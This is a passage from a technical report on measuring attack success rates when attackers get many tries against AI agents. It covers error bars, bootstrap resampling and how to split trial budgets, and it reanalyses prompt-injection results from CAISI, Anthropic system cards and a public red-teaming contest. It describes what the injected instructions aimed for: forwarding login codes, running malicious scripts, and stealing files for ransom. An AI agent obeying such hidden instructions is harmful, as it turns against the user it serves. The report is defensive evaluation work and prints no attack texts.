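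The histogram needs repeated trials because it shows each case's success rate separately. For a case with a success rate p of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 with 100. When p is low, it takes about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or roughly 100 trials for the hard cases in C.

### When no trial succeeds

The textbook standard error for a success rate, the square root of p(1−p)/n where p is the observed rate, is zero when every trial fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this falsely suggests certainty. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on this standard error contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was even lower on smaller tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, which remain reasonable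 near 0 and 1. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use exact binomial probabilities, have at least their nominal coverage but are usually wider than necessary.

Miller prefers the textbook method, but assumes a large number of questions. Attack benchmarks often have only 100 or 200 cases. At that size, the choice of method matters little if the attack success rate is near 50%, but a great deal if it is near zero.

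For a single case with no successes in n trials, an upper limit for p follows from the chance of seeing n failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is the p for which that chance is 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

If all 100 trials fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the chance of success per trial, is about 3%. At p = 3%, the chance of at least one success in another 100 trials is about 95%, so 100 failures cannot rule out a risk that high. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of success within k attempts is at most 5%, a tester needs about 58.4 × k trials with no success, or about 5,840 for k = 100.

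Information from other cases can narrow the range, but this requires an assumption about how success rates vary across cases. If they follow the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from the SABER example, a case with no successes in 100 trials has about a 24% chance of at least one success in the next 100.

The limits are much lower if no attack succeeds on any of 100 cases with 100 trials each. The mean ASR for that set is at most about 0.03%, although a single case could still have p = 3% if the others were unbreakable. The upper limit for ASR@100 is 3.0%, or 3.6% with the two-sided interval that Zhang and colleagues use.

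### Error bars from resampling

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of artificial datasets from the recorded one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. The middle 95% of these results is the interval. The choice of what to redraw depends on the claim:

- For a claim about new cases, the tester redraws whole cases and keeps each case's trials together.
- For a claim about the same cases, the tester redraws the trials within each case.
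- Redrawing cases and then trials within them counts some of the noise twice, because the observed case averages already contain the noise from the trials.

The double counting has little effect in C, but in A, with ten trials per case, it raises the standard error of the mean from 1.4 to about 2.0 points.

Redrawing on two levels makes more sense when each attack run produces one prompt that the tester tries on many cases. Gros and Gleave (2026) used this design in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* to test whether AI judges are harder to manipulate if untrusted text reaches them as the result of a simulated tool call. Three attacker models ran six searches each, and every search produced one attack text, which Gros and Gleave tried on 60 new items. In each of 10,000 bootstrap resamples, they redrew the items and, separately, the searches within each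 attacker model. They used the same items for the defences being compared, so differences in item difficulty mostly cancelled out.

When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, the tool wrapping raised the mean ASR from 28% to 60%, with a 95% interval of 13 to 50 points for the increase. The interval is wide because some searches found very effective texts and others found almost nothing. With the wrapping, the success rates of the 18 texts had a standard deviation of 39 points. If the 18 searches were a simple random sample, that spread alone would give a standard error of about 9 points, whereas treating the 1,080 verdicts as independent would give 1.5. Running more searches would therefore have narrowed the interval far more than adding items.

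Gros and Gleave note that their intervals apply only to these three attacker models. With six searches per model, the bootstrap also underestimates the variance between searches by about a sixth, consistent with Bowyer and colleagues' finding that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small datasets.

Redrawing trials fails more seriously for ASR@k when k equals n. A case with no successes stays unbroken in every artificial dataset, while a case with one success in 100 trials loses it in 37% of redraws. Redrawing can therefore only lower the number of broken cases. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 cases, 100 trials each and p = 1%, intervals from redrawn trials contained the true ASR@100 of 63.4% in only 4% of datasets. The redrawn values average only about 47%.

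For new cases, the remedy is to record only whether each of the K cases broke within n trials, which gives one yes-or-no result per case. If 63 of 100 cases broke, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 53% to 72%. For the same cases, the tester can run many more trials than k, or simulate new data from a fitted model in which unbroken cases can have a small but nonzero p.

### Dividing 10,000 trials

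The following divisions suit different aims. The standard errors assume that the success rates are distributed as in C.

| Quantity | Division of 10,000 trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR, new cases | 5,000 cases × 2 trials | 0.6 points |
| Mean ASR, the same 100 cases | 100 cases × 100 trials | 0.2 points |
| ASR@10, new cases | 1,000 cases × 10 trials | 1.6 points |
| ASR@100, new cases | About 440 cases, up to 100 trials each, stopping at the first success | 0.9 points |
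| Case histogram | 100 cases × 100 trials | At most 5 points for each case |

Running 10,000 cases with one trial each would estimate the mean slightly more precisely, but one trial per case gives no information about ρ. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

New cases also cost money, because people have to write and check them. If a case costs as much as r trials, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of trials per case becomes:

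n = √[r × (1−ρ)/ρ]

With r = 100, this gives about five trials per case for C and 39 for altered letters on Llama 3.1 8B. Precision changes slowly near the optimum, so a rough estimate of ρ is enough.

Using 200 test cases with 50 trials each is a reasonable start for forecasting ASR@1000. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 159 cases, 50 trials per case gave nearly the same fitted parameters as 1,000. That result assumes the Beta distribution is correct, so it doesn't provide evidence about the distribution's shape near zero.

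Kazdan and colleagues instead give the next trial to whichever case looks hardest. In tests on artificial data, this helped most when a few very hard cases were mixed with many easy ones, but on real data they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of their improved fitting method. They also derive the best allocation for a simple estimator when every p is known. This allocation gives the most trials to cases with p = 1/(2k), or 0.5% for ASR@100, and few to cases that are far easier or harder.

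A tester with 200 cases and 10,000 trials who wants the mean, a rough histogram and ASR@100 can work in two stages. The first stage runs 20 trials on each case, 4,000 in total. If the set resembles C, about 76 cases will have no successes. The second stage continues each of those until an attack succeeds or the case reaches 100 trials, which takes about 2,300 more trials. The mean and histogram should use only first-stage trials, because stopping at a success distorts the second-stage success rates. About seven cases will still have no successes, and the remaining 3,700 trials allow roughly 500 more on each.

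If the set resembles B instead, 140 cases will be unbroken after the first stage, and the remaining 6,000 trials allow only 42 more per case. The tester can then report ASR@62, but would need another 5,200 trials to measure ASR@100.

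## What AI developers and government evaluators report about repeated attempts

Government evaluators and AI companies now publish some attack success rates for repeated attempts. Most of these figures concern prompt injection (instructions hidden in an email, file or web page) against AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Each test scenario pairs an ordinary task with a harmful action the attacker wants. Reports typically give the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Together, these figures can show that attacks succeeded more often in some scenarios than in others, but they seldom determine the histogram of success rates across scenarios.

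### The same attack 25 times

An early example came in January 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rates themselves are history. The agent worked in AgentDojo, an open collection of simulated workplaces, where attacks tried to make it do one of five things:

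- send a harmless email to a stranger;
- download and run a malicious script;
- forward a two-factor login code;
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- email out the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom.

The average success rate over the five tasks was 57%. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. CAISI charts the rates for individual tasks, and describes the rate as high for the malicious script and low for the file theft. It also reports that repetition changed the individual rates significantly. CAISI recommends looking at tasks separately because stealing a set of files does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

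If every scenario had p = 57%, a given scenario would have less than a one in a billion chance of surviving 25 independent attempts. About a fifth survived, so their success rates must have been close to zero, and the rest must have averaged about 71% (57/80). The intra-case correlation ρ is therefore roughly one third or more.

### What counts as an attempt

Anthropic reports success by number of attempts in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. An "attempt" is not the same thing from one test to the next:

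| Test | One attempt | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks | The same attack again | 25 |
| Opus 4.6, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | An attack from a fixed pool written by people | 100 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, coding and computer use | The next try by an automated attacker | 200 |
| Opus 4.6, web browsing | One of ten different attack texts | 10 |
| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | An attack from a fixed set of 1,130 | 15 |

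Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the largest increase. In the computer-use test, the agent operates a graphical interface while Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, refines its attacks. With the model's extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% at 200. With safeguards, it rose from 9.7% to 57.1%. In the coding test, Shade failed on all 200 attempts.

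The 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic later said that its computer-use test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. With only 14, the 95% Wilson interval around the higher figure would run from 52% to 92% for new scenarios of the same kind. A single attempt on each of 14 scenarios would give a multiple of about 7.1%, so it could not produce the 17.8%. That figure is probably the share of all 2,800 attempts that succeeded, which would make it an average over the whole attack, including Shade's later tries.

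For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a much flatter curve on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. Across 28 scenarios, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% at 15. In the same chart, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 on Opus 5. The test conditions differed slightly, because Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while the other models ran through their public services, which may have had some. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable either, because it was one of the models used to develop the attacks.

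The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates this newer model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. That comparison does not show how quickly attack success grows with further attempts.

### Reading two totals with the formula

Since unbroken scenarios contribute no successes, dividing the share of successful attempts by the share of broken scenarios gives the average success rate within the broken ones. The next table shows this rate for several of Anthropic's tests without safeguards and with extended thinking. It also shows the share of scenarios that would have broken if all attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard.

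| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | If equally hard | Average in broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, 200 attempts | 17.8% | 78.6% | Practically 100% | 23% |
| Opus 5, computer use, 200 attempts | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) | 66% | 7.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, 200 attempts | 0.56% | 33% (13 of 40) | 67% | 1.7% |
| Opus 5, web browsing, 10 attempts | 3.70% | 9% (11 of 129) | 31% | 43% |
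| Sonnet 5, web browsing, 10 attempts | 0.93% | 7% (9 of 129) | 9% | 13% |

The two middle rows for Opus 5 have almost the same share of successful attempts, but an attacker with 200 tries would break one scenario in 14 in the first test, on computer use, and one in three in the second. In the computer-use test, the totals determine the whole histogram. The 0.54% corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all on one scenario, so that scenario broke in 15 of its 200 attempts and the other 13 never broke. ρ is still only about 0.07, because that scenario resisted most attempts. When the success rate is low, ρ can therefore be low even if every success falls on one scenario.

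In the browsing results, attempts succeeded four times as often on Opus 5 as on the smaller Sonnet 5, but the attacker broke nearly as many scenarios on Sonnet 5 (nine) as on Opus 5 (11). Sonnet 5's nine broken scenarios share only 12 successes, so at least six of them broke exactly once. By the rule for estimating whether a union is still growing, the tenth attempt was therefore expected to break 0.6 to 0.8 new scenarios. With a few more attempts, the number of scenarios broken on Sonnet 5 could have matched or exceeded the number on Opus 5. That depends on how many of Opus 5's 11 scenarios also broke only once, which can't be determined from the totals.

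On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, the evidence that scenarios differ in difficulty is weak for Opus 5. If every scenario had a 0.2% success rate per attempt, 3.0% would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with the reported 2.0%. But the 0.2% is rounded, and true values from 0.15% to 0.25% would give 2.2% to 3.7%. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, 0.2% is only about two successes, so the curve for Opus 5 is based on very few. The gap is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a uniform 3.1% success rate per attempt would give 38% at 15 attempts, nearly twice the reported 20.0%.

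### Attempts that learn from each other

The simplest explanation for these gaps is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. But the formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and Shade's attempts may well depend on one another because it adapts its attacks.

Steady improvement alone would push the result in the wrong direction. Suppose that Shade's chance of success rises in the same way on every scenario, from p₁ on the first attempt to p₂₀₀ on the last, and that luck on one attempt has no effect on the next. All 200 attempts then fail with probability

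(1−p₁) × (1−p₂) × … × (1−p₂₀₀)

A product of factors with a given average is largest when the factors are all equal. Improvement would therefore make survival less likely than the formula predicts from the average success rate. More scenarios would break than predicted, but in Anthropic's results fewer did.

Luck that carries over from one attempt to the next can explain the gap. An attacker that happens to find a working text early and keeps using variations of it will succeed many times on that scenario, while an attacker that doesn't may fail 200 times on a scenario that is no harder. The 15 successes on one Opus 5 scenario could all come from one such discovery. Telling this apart from a real difference in difficulty takes at least two independent runs on each scenario. Judge errors that recur on particular scenarios could also concentrate successes.

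### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it made the agent carry out the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

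Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios with at least one success ranged from 35% (13 of 37) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader who sees only the per-attempt rate could think Claude Opus 4.5 is almost immune, even though attacks succeeded at least once in about a third of scenarios.

The two diverge partly because participants chose where to spend their effort. If scenario i has success rate p_i and receives m_i attempts, the expected share of successful attempts is:

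Σ m_i p_i / Σ m_i

The share of all attempts that succeed weights each scenario by its number of attempts, whereas the mean ASR weights all scenarios equally. If two scenarios have success rates of 50% and 1%, and attackers stop at the first success, they need on average two attempts for the first and 100 for the second, so about 2% of all attempts succeed. The mean ASR is 25.5%, and attackers eventually succeed in both scenarios. Contest participants could continue after a success, so the example exaggerates the effect, but making more attempts on harder scenarios still lowers the share that succeed.

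The contest's rules also affect its success rate in other ways. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts (67,634), and the rest count as failures. Of the submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario. This prevents copied attacks from inflating the totals, but it discards the repeats that would show how reliably a given attack works.

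The formula is also less useful when attempts are spread unevenly across scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If all scenarios had been equally hard and received the same number of attempts, attacks with a 0.5% success rate would have broken about 80% of them. Only 35% were broken, which suggests that difficulty varied widely, but some scenarios may have received few attempts.

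Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. They took this as confirmation that even the more robust models remain susceptible to sustained attack. But the count includes repeated successes on scenarios that had already been broken, so it could keep growing indefinitely even if only one scenario were vulnerable. Plotting the number of newly broken scenarios against the number of attempts would show whether more attempts expose new weaknesses.

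Their 95% intervals are very narrow, for example 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, and appear to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent. That assumption is hard to defend when there were only 18 tool-use scenarios and a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the results. In one group of 63 successful attacks, nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The ranking of models is more reliable, since most models were attacked by 130 to 160 different people, and success rates showed no clear relation to the number of attackers.

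### The same model under different attacks

Testing a model with a fixed set of attacks measures only its resistance to those attacks, and a new attack can produce a very different result. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in AgentDojo's simulated office. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for the model being tested on some of the user tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments.

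Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 contains a similar comparison. When the computer-use agent ran without extended thinking, the original version of Shade succeeded in 7.1% of scenarios within 200 attempts, and a stronger version succeeded in 85.7%. If both tests used 14 scenarios, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from one to 12 with the same model and the same number of attempts. Extrapolating the first curve could not have predicted the second, because ASR@k describes further attempts of the same kind.

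Changes in grading and the choice of attacks can lower reported success rates. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for one, ten and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's later card gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% for 100 attempts on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, with corrected grading and without attacks by the users themselves. The drop from 63% to 16.5% is therefore not evidence that the model became safer.

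Measured success rates also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A collection made mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more robust than it is. Re-running old attacks can also make a new model look too robust. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that difference may exist because none of the attacks had been developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

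Old attack collections eventually stop distinguishing between models. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, similarly reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% on the newer benchmark shows that saturation is specific to a particular set of attacks.

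Anthropic warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security" and uses Shade partly for that reason. But in the coding test of Opus 5, Shade had been trained on earlier models, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 might do better. However, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for scoring and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The size of these opposing effects is unknown, so the results are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting how often real attacks succeed.

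### The counts behind the totals

Anthropic's tables for Opus 5 give totals for each model and configuration, but not the number of successes on each scenario or the overlap between configurations. The attacker broke exactly one of the 14 computer-use scenarios in each configuration, with or without extended thinking and with or without safeguards, but the totals do not show whether it was the same one each time. In the coding test of another model, Mythos 5, adding a safeguard lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from eight to 11. Chance could easily produce these changes, since there were only 36 successes without the safeguard and 33 with it. A list of the scenarios broken with and without the safeguard would help to show whether it protected some and left others exposed.

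Overlap also matters for Anthropic's strongest protection in the browsing test, which checks incoming data for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic writes that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points, but an unusually well-disguised attack could get past both. Anthropic tested the layers together, so the result doesn't depend on their independence. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar new scenarios with a successful attack at about 2.3%.

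The published reasons for withholding data mostly concern the attacks themselves. Dziemian and colleagues describe the most widely effective attack templates only in general terms to prevent misuse. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that had worked on none of the closed models. They gave each participating company the data on its own models and the open ones, and gave the full dataset to the British and American government institutes. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* states that CAISI plans to use the data it receives to improve its own measurements and advise on the design of future contests.

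Secrecy can hinder developers too. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, extended thinking raised the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7% at 100 attempts, though it had lowered the rate for earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not investigate why because Gray Swan does not share the scenarios or the model's responses with it. Withholding them makes it harder for a company to train on the test, even by accident.

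Neither reason applies strongly to numbers. A table of successes per scenario, with each scenario labelled only by a code, contains no attack text and reveals little about the test. For Anthropic's computer-use results, the table would need 14 numbers per configuration.
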